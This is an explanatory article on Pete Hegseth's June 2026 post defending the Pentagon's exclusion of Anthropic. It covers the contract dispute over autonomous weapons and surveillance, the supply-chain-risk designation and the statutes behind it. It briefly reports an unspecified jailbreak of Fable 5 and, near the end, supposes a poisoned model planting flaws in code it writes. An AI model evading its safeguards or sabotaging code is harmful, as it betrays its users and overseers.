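# Pete Hegseth's June 2026 defense of the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

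## What did Hegseth say about Anthropic in June 2026?

Pete Hegseth is the US Defense Secretary, the head of the Pentagon. Anthropic is an American AI company whose models go by the family name Claude. In February 2026 the two fell out over the terms on which the military could use Claude, and Hegseth announced that he was shutting the company out of military work. On Saturday, June 13, 2026, he came back to the subject on the social platform X. "Three months ago, @DeptofWar kicked @AnthropicAI out of our building—forever," he wrote. One more sentence followed: "Every passing day proves why that was the right move." The wording comes from The Hill's *Hegseth, White House allies intensify attacks on Anthropic* (2026). (@DeptofWar is the Pentagon's account; the department now calls itself the Department of War.)

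News outlets covered the post within a day. The Italian news agency LaPresse ran a story about it from Washington on June 14. On Monday, *The Fable 5 Crisis Continues* (2026), from the newsletter of the AI news podcast The AI Daily Brief, listed the post among the reasons to see that weekend's fight as political as well as technical.

Hegseth made three claims in those 21 words: that the removal happened three months earlier, that it is permanent, and that events since have proved it right. The date is roughly accurate, since he had announced the exclusion on February 27, about three and a half months (106 days) before the post. "Forever" is more doubtful, because Anthropic had been suing since March to undo the exclusion, and whether it lasted was partly up to judges. The Pentagon had not fully removed Claude either. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off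 Anthropic by October*, described a migration still under way in September.

Hegseth gave no reasons for his claim that events had proved him right. He named no incident, model or failing, so readers had to infer his meaning from the timing. The day before, a government directive had led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer worldwide. Both The Hill and LaPresse reported the post as a response to that.

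### The company and its models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, founded the company in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees. Anthropic has always presented itself as more careful about safety than its rivals, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this irritated President Trump's allies in the technology industry well before the Pentagon dispute. In the fall of 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused the company of using "fearmongering" about AI to manipulate the government.

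Three Anthropic models with easily confused names matter here. Mythos Preview is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations from April 2026. Most reports that spring called it "Mythos". Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on June 9, with safeguards that block requests on some topics. Mythos 5 is the model underneath Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s*, Fortune).

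Anthropic withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 12. The company said then that customers would keep access to all its other models, apparently including Mythos Preview. Press coverage was less clear. Fortune wrote in a headline that the White House was shutting down Anthropic's "Mythos model", and a reader who had followed the story since April could easily have taken that to mean Mythos Preview.

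In February, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it lets the government exclude the supplier from contracts. He also banned the use of Claude within the Pentagon. According to The Hill, the designation came after Amodei sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

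### Dates, February to September 2026

- February 24: Hegseth meets Amodei and gives him until Friday evening to allow the military unfettered use of Claude. If Amodei refuses, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), the Pentagon will either declare the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry, to make it adapt its model to military needs.
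- February 27: Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces the designation, as told in AP's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety* (2026). Some agencies, the Pentagon among them, get six months to phase the products out.
- March 9: Anthropic sues to undo the designation, AP (2026) reports.
- April: Anthropic starts giving Mythos Preview to selected organizations.
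- May: The White House warms to Anthropic while the Pentagon holds firm. Contractors tell The Hill that they are waiting for clarity and preparing to switch models at the same time.
- June 9: Anthropic releases Fable 5.
- June 12: At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time Anthropic receives an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It disables both models for everyone.
- June 13: Hegseth writes his post.
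- June 15: Anthropic meets Commerce Department officials to try to end the suspension, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*.
- July 1: The White House clears both models after a cybersecurity review and access returns, as Ticong (2026), in *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*, reports. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) counts a 20-day showdown.
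- Late August: A federal judge in San Francisco rules for Anthropic. The headline of PBS News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) gives the tone of the decision.
- September 4: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, says the company is still a designated supply-chain risk. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had just indicated that Trump and Anthropic were "in tune". The contrast is the subject of FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).
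- September 11: Vincent reports that the Pentagon expects to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.
- September 25: A federal appeals court upholds the Pentagon's exclusion of the company, as reported in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

When Hegseth wrote "forever", the six-month phase-out had more than two months left and no court had given a final ruling. Other parts of the administration had moved closer to Anthropic over the spring.

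### Who joined in

Several officials criticized Anthropic that weekend, Sacks at the greatest length. Tom's Hardware noted that he had by then left the czar's post and was co-chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He too posted on X on Saturday, and *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI, quotes much of what he wrote. Sacks wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) in Fable 5. According to him, officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or take the model down, "Dario refused," and the administration then issued the export control "reluctantly".

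Sacks also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. He argued that the company had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon in need of regulation and could hardly then describe a jailbreak of it as not serious. The charge has some force, and people outside the administration also saw a tension. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, traced the company's path from a 19,000-word essay of warnings to a White House shutdown in six months. But Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed found a small number of minor flaws, all previously known, and that other publicly available models could find the same ones without any bypass.

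Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, backed the directive on X and questioned the company's motives. "Some things are simply more important than revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation," Davies wrote. Of the officials named in that weekend's coverage, Davies came closest to Hegseth in tone.

Unnamed officials made other complaints. One senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) claimed that the company had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity. Another official made the milder, and maybe more revealing, complaint that Anthropic had done a poor job of talking to the administration and appreciating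 the ideological differences, and that the two sides "speak in different languages."

Sacks and Hegseth made different arguments. Sacks said that anyone tying the directive to "the prior Anthropic issues" was wrong, that the administration valued the company's technical capabilities, and that he wanted Fable 5 back on general release as soon as possible. On the same day, Hegseth spoke only about the prior issue and said the break was permanent. If Hegseth meant the directive as his proof, he was drawing the link that Sacks had denied, and if Sacks was right, it is hard to see how the directive could vindicate the Pentagon.

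### What the critics answered

Most critics objected to the directive itself and saw Hegseth's post mainly as a clue to its motive. The entrepreneur Erik Voorhees thought it more likely that the jailbreak was not very serious and that the administration was using it to punish Anthropic for refusing to submit earlier. The journalist Ashlee Vance, who was at Anthropic's headquarters that Friday, wrote that federal officials dislike Amodei because he won't do everything they ask. Both were guessing at officials' motives, but Hegseth, a cabinet secretary, made the guess easier to believe by gloating about the old dispute the day after the directive.

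Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the move was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery," Nolan reported, but he called it "simply cartoonish" either way. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models if openness could end in a ban.

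Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors light regulation, had limited sympathy for Anthropic because the company had so often invited regulators in. He admitted he was tempted to say that it had played stupid games and won stupid prizes. But he objected that a handful of officials had forced a company to take down a product with millions of users over concerns they had neither published nor explained. The AI Daily Brief counted 40 signers of an open letter from cybersecurity specialists, led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. Stan, writing the same day, put the number of experts demanding a reversal at more than 100. The signers argued that other models could do what Fable 5 did and that defenders needed such tools to protect their own systems.

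In a reaction collected by the newsletter thezvi, Ball was also baffled that an administration willing to export advanced AI chips to China would stop the British, and every other foreigner, from using "our best models". An administration official seems to have agreed that the models were the best available. According to Nolan, the official told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same national security risk, because none exceeded the capability Mythos had reached. So by mid-June the government was treating Anthropic's newest models as too powerful to leave in foreign hands, while Hegseth was congratulating himself on having none of the company's products in the Pentagon.

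That is awkward for Hegseth, though it isn't a contradiction. His objection had always been to the supplier. On February 27 he demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic’s models for every LAWFUL purpose" (Breaking Defense, 2026), so he presumably thought the models were good. On the most favorable reading of his June post, Anthropic had now treated the whole government as it had treated the Pentagon, putting its own judgment first when officials asked for something on national security grounds. Some people with no stake in the Pentagon's case had a related worry. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that Anthropic sincerely traces every controversial decision back to safety, and that this has given it total confidence in its own judgment. He found that alarming in a company trying to build superintelligence.

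This reading depends on Sacks's account of the Friday phone calls, which Anthropic disputes. The company says it got a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. The two complaints are also nearly opposite. In February the Pentagon objected that Anthropic placed too many limits on what a customer could do with Claude, while in June the administration objected that the limits on Fable 5 were too easy to get around. The June dispute did not concern how Claude had performed for a military user or whether Anthropic had ever failed one.

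Posts like Hegseth's also drew criticism as a way of governing. In March, Techdirt's *Hegseth’s War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* (2026) had treated the government's campaign against the company as a plain free-speech case. After the August ruling, *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) made a similar complaint from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank where a Republican administration might expect more sympathy. Calvert saw serious problems in officials making flimsy national security allegations against a business and lambasting it on social media.

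## Why did the Pentagon and Anthropic fall out?

The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over one contract term. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows, but Anthropic would not give up its exceptions for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The military had used Claude under both exceptions since 2024, apparently without complaint.

### The working relationship, 2024 to 2025

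The fullest account of these years is the statement of facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's favor by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Much of it rests on evidence that Anthropic submitted and the government did not dispute.

Anthropic reached the military mostly through other companies, chiefly the data analytics contractor Palantir and cloud providers such as Amazon. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security users that refuses fewer requests about classified documents or military operations. The Pentagon's security agency for contractors vetted Anthropic for 18 months, then granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's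 xAI got similar deals with the same ceiling, but at the start of 2026 Claude was still the only model of its class on the Pentagon's classified networks.

The two usage restrictions applied the whole time, but only as written terms, since Anthropic could not see what military users typed and had no technical means of stopping them. Most of its other rules were looser for the military than for civilians. By January 2026, military users could use Claude to run offensive cyber operations and analyze foreign intelligence. Press reports tended to quote the stricter public policy, which made the gap between the two sides look wider than it was. For instance, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) cited the public policy's bans on designing weapons and on "battlefield management applications".

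In August 2025 Under Secretary Emil Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work. The Republic, an Indiana newspaper, reported that he then began scrutinizing Anthropic's contracts, some of which dated from the Biden administration. Michael later said on a podcast that he was shocked to discover how much the Pentagon depended on Claude, and Fortune (2026) reported that he blamed the eventual break on this discovery.

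### Negotiations over "all lawful uses"

The failed talks began in the fall of 2025 and concerned GenAI.mil, a portal that gives the Pentagon's three million staff access to commercial AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic it could join only if it dropped every usage restriction and accepted a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Later, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the Pentagon extended the demand to all its uses of Claude, present and future. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept two.

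The quarrel about autonomous weapons started with GenAI.mil, a platform used for more ordinary work. It opened in December with Google's Gemini and without Claude. About two months later, it had 1.2 million users, who were doing research, making spreadsheets and writing job descriptions, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI use* (2026).

Michael and Amodei began trading emails and draft contract language on December 4. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand a standing order. In a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), he told his acquisition chief to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. He wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and wrote that the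 risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making a model behave as people intend. After that memorandum, Michael could hardly have signed a contract with Anthropic's exceptions unless Hegseth backed down.

The clause mattered most for weapons. The Pentagon had long said it preferred "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, a higher standard than the law on the use of force. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out that under the new language, a use of AI only had to meet the ordinary legal standard. Hegseth did not rescind the old preference, so commanders could read the two together in different ways or ignore the older one.

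In a speech at SpaceX three days after signing the memorandum, Hegseth dismissed AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". A person familiar with his thinking said he meant Anthropic, according to *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (Albergotti, 2026). Michael and Amodei stayed polite in private. On January 15, Amodei wrote that his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running its operations.

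But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Better models and more testing could in time answer a worry about reliability, but an objection based on values is much harder to resolve. Pentagon officials seem to have heard mainly the objection about values. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), one official called Anthropic the most "ideological" of the AI labs.

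### Anthropic's case for the two restrictions

On weapons, Anthropic argued mainly that Claude was not reliable enough to wage lethal warfare without human oversight. A large language model like Claude produces text by sampling from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different answers, and it sometimes states falsehoods confidently. Anthropic told the court that it had never trained or tested Claude for such warfare. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, added that machines could not yet be relied on to exercise the judgment professional troops show every day. He concluded that supplying Claude for this purpose would endanger American soldiers as well as civilians.

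He did not object to such weapons in principle. He called the partly autonomous ones used in Ukraine vital to the defense of democracy and said fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He wrote that he had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

Michael answered that sometimes no human can react fast enough. He told DefenseScoop, as an example, that the military would have 90 seconds to shoot down a hypersonic missile launched from China. On the podcast he asked who could oppose a laser that takes down drones by itself over a base full of sleeping soldiers. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that he traced the whole dispute over autonomy to a debate about Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defense system. Michael also told the court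 that in a December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. If they did say that, his alarm is understandable.

Still, Michael had picked the easiest cases for autonomy. A laser that shoots at drones is very different from a weapon that selects people to kill, and Anthropic seems to have made concessions on defensive uses. Its complaint cites an NBC News story of February 25 whose headline included the company's statement that the military could use its systems for missile defense. No official seems to have argued that Claude was good enough to make lethal decisions alone. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's AI initiatives, called Anthropic's limits "reasonable". He thought language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", least of all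 for fully autonomous weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump orders all federal agencies to phase out use of Anthropic technology*.

The surveillance dispute was about what the law allows. US agencies may buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself. Combining them into a profile used to take an analyst's time, and no agency had enough analysts to do it for everyone. A powerful model can do it automatically for any number of people. This makes possible in practice a kind of mass surveillance that Congress had no reason to forbid when it wrote the rules, and an "all lawful uses" clause would permit it. Amodei also had a technical concern, that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user had intended.

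The obvious retort is that if the law has fallen behind, Congress should update it. Michael complained that Anthropic wanted rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed". That was true of the surveillance restriction, because Amodei argued that the law allowed too much. Albergotti, who has some sympathy for the company, wrote that technologists have never fully controlled what others do with their inventions, and that the alternative, shaky as it may seem, is to rely on the rule of law.

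Anthropic could reply that it was declining to sell its own product for one purpose, not making law for anyone. Congress could still legislate, and the Pentagon could still buy from someone else. That is a good answer as long as other suppliers exist, but in early 2026 the Pentagon had almost none for classified work.

### The Pentagon's case against them

Michael's main argument was that the government, not companies, should set limits on the military. Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and the armed forces comply. In his view, a company that adds its own restrictions is making military policy without having been elected. "That is not democratic," he told reporters on February 19. He said he wanted guardrails, but ones "tuned for military applications", since a company could hardly sell AI to the Pentagon and then forbid its use for the Pentagon's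 work.

Dependence made this more urgent, because commanders who plan operations around a model cannot be sure what they will be able to do with it if its maker has reserved the right to refuse some lawful uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, called this "operational uncertainty", writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. In September a federal appeals court similarly found that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

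The democratic argument justifies little. The Pentagon had agreed to both restrictions and worked under them for two years. If it no longer liked them, it could decline to renew and hire another supplier, and nobody at Anthropic denied this. Amodei called the choice of contractors the Pentagon's "prerogative" and offered more than once to help move its work to a competitor. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that she saw no real security concern in the way officials were presenting the matter, only "a tussle over control and power".

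In the Pentagon's defense, terms that suit a first trial of a technology may not suit its use across an entire military, and any customer can ask for better terms. Michael also hoped to keep Anthropic, which he called one of America's "national champions" in AI. He compared the moment to 2018, when Google pulled out of Project Maven, a military AI program, after a staff revolt. Google later came back.

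Officials also argued that other companies had accepted the clause, which was partly true. Axios reported that xAI had signed a contract to bring its Grok model into classified systems, but it was unclear whether Grok could fully replace Claude. Google had not yet reached a deal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to employees that his company shared Anthropic's red lines, then announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. OpenAI may therefore have accepted the clause while still believing that it had kept its red lines. In mid-February, a Pentagon official had conceded that the other companies' models were "just behind" Claude for specialized government work.

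### The ultimatum

Hegseth and Amodei met at the Pentagon on Tuesday, February 24. Hegseth brought his deputy, Steve Feinberg, and his spokesman, along with Michael and the Pentagon's acquisition chief and general counsel. One official called the meeting "not warm and fuzzy at all", but another source told Axios that it was cordial and that nobody raised their voice. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, also attended, and the government has not disputed her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them and that no vendor would ever hold a veto over it. He also brought up a claim, which Amodei denied, that Anthropic had questioned Claude's part in a raid on Venezuela. According to Heck, Hegseth did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

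Hegseth ended with his Friday deadline for accepting "all lawful uses" and the two threats he would act on if Anthropic refused. One was to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. The other was to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel a company to accept particular contracts and put them first when national defense requires it, as happened with vaccines and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. A senior official told Axios that the aim here would be to make Anthropic adapt Claude to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards.

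It was an unusually hostile use of the law, and Anthropic might have fought it in court. One defense consultant suggested the company could argue that the act is meant to speed up production of commercially available goods, while the Pentagon was using custom-built software. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so no court had to decide the question.

Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", which seems right. The government designates a supplier to get a dangerous product out of its systems, but it uses the Defense Production Act to secure a product it needs. Forcing Anthropic to build the military a version of Claude with fewer safeguards would have been reckless if Claude was dangerous, and banning Claude would have hurt the military if it was essential.

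The threats to invoke the act and to label Anthropic a supply chain risk are hard to reconcile. A product can be dangerous because its user depends on it and does not trust its maker, though someone with that worry would line up a replacement first. An official had said before the meeting, "The only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them." Hegseth presented the threats as alternatives, but another official said after the meeting that if Anthropic did not give in, Hegseth would see that the act was invoked and would "also label Anthropic a supply chain risk".

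The Pentagon made a last offer on the night of February 25. Michael said in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* that it offered to acknowledge in writing its existing policies on autonomous weapons and the federal laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans, and that it invited Anthropic to take part in its AI ethics board. Anthropic replied that the new language "made virtually no progress" and came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

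By this point the Pentagon was saying that it had no interest in either use. CBS News asked Michael why it would not rule them out in the contract. He said that law and Pentagon policy already barred them, and that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing." He also said that with China developing its own military AI, the Pentagon would never promise a company in writing not to defend itself. These two answers are in tension. If existing rules already prevented the uses, a contract term repeating them would barely have restricted the Pentagon further. If the Pentagon wanted to keep the option open for a future war, Anthropic had reason to want more than an acknowledgment of current policy, especially on weapons, where the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy.

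Amodei published his refusal on Thursday, February 26. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request, but would prefer to keep serving the military with the two safeguards in place. O'Brien (2026) reported that the company was not walking away from negotiations.

The deadline was about 5 p.m. on Friday. Trump posted his ban at 3:47 p.m., and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk shortly after five. Michael and Amodei kept exchanging drafts after that. On the morning of March 4, Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here." At 8:48 that evening, Anthropic received a letter from Hegseth, dated the day before, confirming the designation.

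## What did the government ban, and under what powers?

In the week from February 27, the government took five measures against Anthropic that differed widely in reach and legal backing. News reports usually refer to them as a single measure, "the ban."

### Five measures in a week

In a post on Truth Social, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful while the Pentagon and others phased its products out. He cited no statute. By early April, the government had issued no government-wide instructions to carry out the post and no exclusion order under the federal supply-chain law, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026).

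A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted two orders. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he declared that, effective immediately, no "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Lawyers call this a secondary boycott because it hurts a company through the firms that trade with it. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain ‘risk’* described the order literally, as barring virtually any company doing business with the Pentagon from working with Anthropic.

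The boycott could have crippled Anthropic if it had been enforced literally. Google and Amazon's cloud business each own 10 percent or more of Anthropic's stock, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), and both sell to the military. Each would have had to choose between the Pentagon and a company it partly owns. Yet under the same post, Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, so the military would have kept using a product that even its furniture suppliers were barred from using.

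The formal designation of March 3 came in two letters. The first cited Section 3252, which only the Pentagon can use, and excluded Anthropic, as contractor or subcontractor, from procurements involving national security systems, with no end date. The second cited Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which other agencies can use too. Hegseth applied Section 4713 as broadly as the statute allows, taking "all" the procurement actions it lists against "all" of Anthropic's products in "all" the procurements it covers. Anthropic did not see the written determination behind the Section 4713 letter until March 19, ten days after it had sued.

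The fifth measure was a memo from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, giving Pentagon components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates the memo March 5, while CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, which broke the story, dates it March 6.

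Davies told officials to start with the systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defense. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify full compliance by the 180-day deadline. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for "mission-critical activities" with no viable alternative. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, still expected "a flurry of waiver requests" because most vendors would find it very hard to certify that no trace of Anthropic remained in their supply chain.

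On April 2 Davies replaced the memorandum with an almost identical one that restarted the countdown, moving the deadline from September 2 to September 29. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) compared the two and found that the new one no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Davies probably dropped the phrase because a court order suspending the February 27 directives and the Section 3252 designation took effect the same day. The order still allowed the Pentagon to switch to other AI providers by lawful means, and without the phrase the memorandum looked more like an ordinary decision to change suppliers.

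### The two statutes

The Pentagon could stop buying Claude without a special statute. Like any agency, it can end a contract for its own convenience, decline to award the next one, or negotiate with a main contractor to remove a subcontractor.

The government answered that these tools are too slow and narrow when a product can arrive through other companies. Eric Hamilton, the Justice Department lawyer defending the Section 3252 designation, argued at the March 24 hearing in San Francisco that the Pentagon should not have to go contract by contract to keep Claude out of its systems, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War*, a spectator's account. This is reasonable, since the military got much of its access to Claude through Palantir and cloud providers.

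Section 3252 is in Title 10 of the U.S. Code (*Armed Forces*). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, quoted most of Section 4713 in its September opinion. Anthropic's brief describes the steps that come before a designation.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The secretaries of defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force | Heads of federal agencies, including the Pentagon |
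| Who may be a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the product or its data |
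| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Steps before the findings | Consultation with procurement or other relevant officials | A joint recommendation, with a risk assessment, from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs |
| Notice | To committees of Congress, with a discussion of the less intrusive measures considered | To the supplier, which gets 30 days to respond; the agency head may delay this for an urgent national security interest |
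| What the agency may exclude | The supplier's part in contracts and subcontracts for national security systems and for technology bought to go into them | The supplier's part in the agency's information-technology contracts and subcontracts |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court, here the one in San Francisco | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |

The most important difference between the two laws is that Section 3252 refers to "an adversary" and Section 4713 to "any person". Section 3252 does not define "adversary", but the Pentagon's 2012 instructions for an earlier version of the provision described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". To use Section 3252 against Anthropic, Hegseth had to treat an American company with a Top Secret clearance as an adversary. He did not have to do so under Section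 4713, because "any person" plainly includes an American company.

Anthropic replied that the rest of the definition still limits Section 4713. It reads words like "sabotage" and "maliciously" as describing covert, hostile acts, which would exclude arguing publicly for a contract term. That reading is disputable because, grammatically, "maliciously" modifies only the introduction of unwanted functions, so "otherwise manipulate" could include limits that a supplier openly builds into its product. Either way, Section 4713 was the safer choice for the government, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under it in September.

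The district court supposed that Congress let the government act under Section 3252 without warning the supplier because most hostile suppliers would be foreign actors without due process rights, and that the report to Congress serves as the check instead. Under Section 4713, the government must normally tell the supplier the case against it first. Hegseth skipped that step by declaring an urgent national security interest. Anthropic thought the claim of urgency absurd, since he had allowed the military to keep using Claude for up to six months and his officials were still negotiating with the company.

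Section 3252 also applies to particular procurements. The contract or the competition for it must include a requirement about supply-chain risk. *Notice of Supply Chain Risk*, the Pentagon's standard 2022 notice to bidders, warns that the government may use the statute and may draw on secret intelligence when it does. These provisions don't let the Pentagon tell a contractor whom to deal with outside its Pentagon contracts.

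The Pentagon sits on the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that manages supply-chain risk, and Anthropic's lawyers warned that a Section 4713 designation might start a process ending in the company's removal from the whole government. Such a removal would have given Trump's order the legal form it lacked.

### How the government had used these powers before

Congress passed both laws with foreign threats in mind. Section 3252 grew out of a worry in 2010 that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack. Before the 2018 act, senators studied the cases of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company with alleged ties to Russian intelligence, and of the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. Such designations were once largely confined to hardware, telecommunications and companies owned by US adversaries, according to *U.S. Government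 Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, a note to contractors from the law firm Taft.

Anthropic, a litigant in the case, knew of no earlier designation under Section 4713 and only one public use of the wider 2018 act, against a Swiss company with Russian backing. Other sources broadly agree. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, called the act "rarely used". In an April 8 order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the D.C. Circuit said the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and found almost no precedent to help. CBS News reported that the government had never designated an American company a supply-chain risk before.

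Earlier exclusions could have happened quietly, because Section 3252 lets the Pentagon withhold its reasons for excluding a supplier, and no federal court may then review the decision to withhold them. Hegseth, however, announced Anthropic's exclusion on X four days before he signed anything.

Because this was the first such use of the statute, contractors had no earlier case to consult when they tried to work out what they could still do with Claude. Being the first does not make the use unlawful, and Congress did write "any person" in the statute.

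### What Hegseth's post forbade, and what his lawyers defended

By March 24 the government had stopped defending the boycott. At the hearing that day, Judge Rita Lin asked Hamilton whether Hegseth's sentence about contractors had "no legal effect at all", and he said, "Correct." When she asked why Hegseth had written it, Hamilton answered, "I don't know," according to Law & Crime's *I find that pretty surprising*.

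Hamilton argued that the post only announced action to come, because Hegseth had just directed the Pentagon to make a designation, and that no company would face liability for ignoring the post. He also conceded that Section 3252 "does not go as far" as the post. He knew of no authority that would let the Pentagon bar all contractors from using a company's products in unrelated work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge suggests Pentagon’s ‘supply-chain risk’ label is ‘punishing’ Anthropic*.

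Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation both barred contractors from supplying Claude as part of a weapons system. The designation applied because equipment integral to a weapon counts as a national security system. The nearest real example is Maven, a targeting system that reportedly uses Claude. The Pentagon buys Maven from Palantir, so Claude could have stayed in the software even if the Pentagon had ended all its own contracts with Anthropic.

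It was unclear whether the designation covered a weapons maker that got Claude through a cloud provider. According to Wiley, the government said the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on the job in question, so the weapons maker might have argued that Anthropic was not its subcontractor. That argument would probably have failed, because the statute also covers technology bought to go into such a system.

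The post also barred contractors from using Claude to write code for military systems. Government lawyers said the Section 3252 designation did not, provided the contractor used Claude as a tool under a general license. The regulations support that reading, because they leave out equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract". The Pentagon could still tell its contractors not to code with Claude, but it would need some other authority. This limit is odd if the aim is to prevent sabotage, since a poisoned model could presumably plant flaws in the code it writes.

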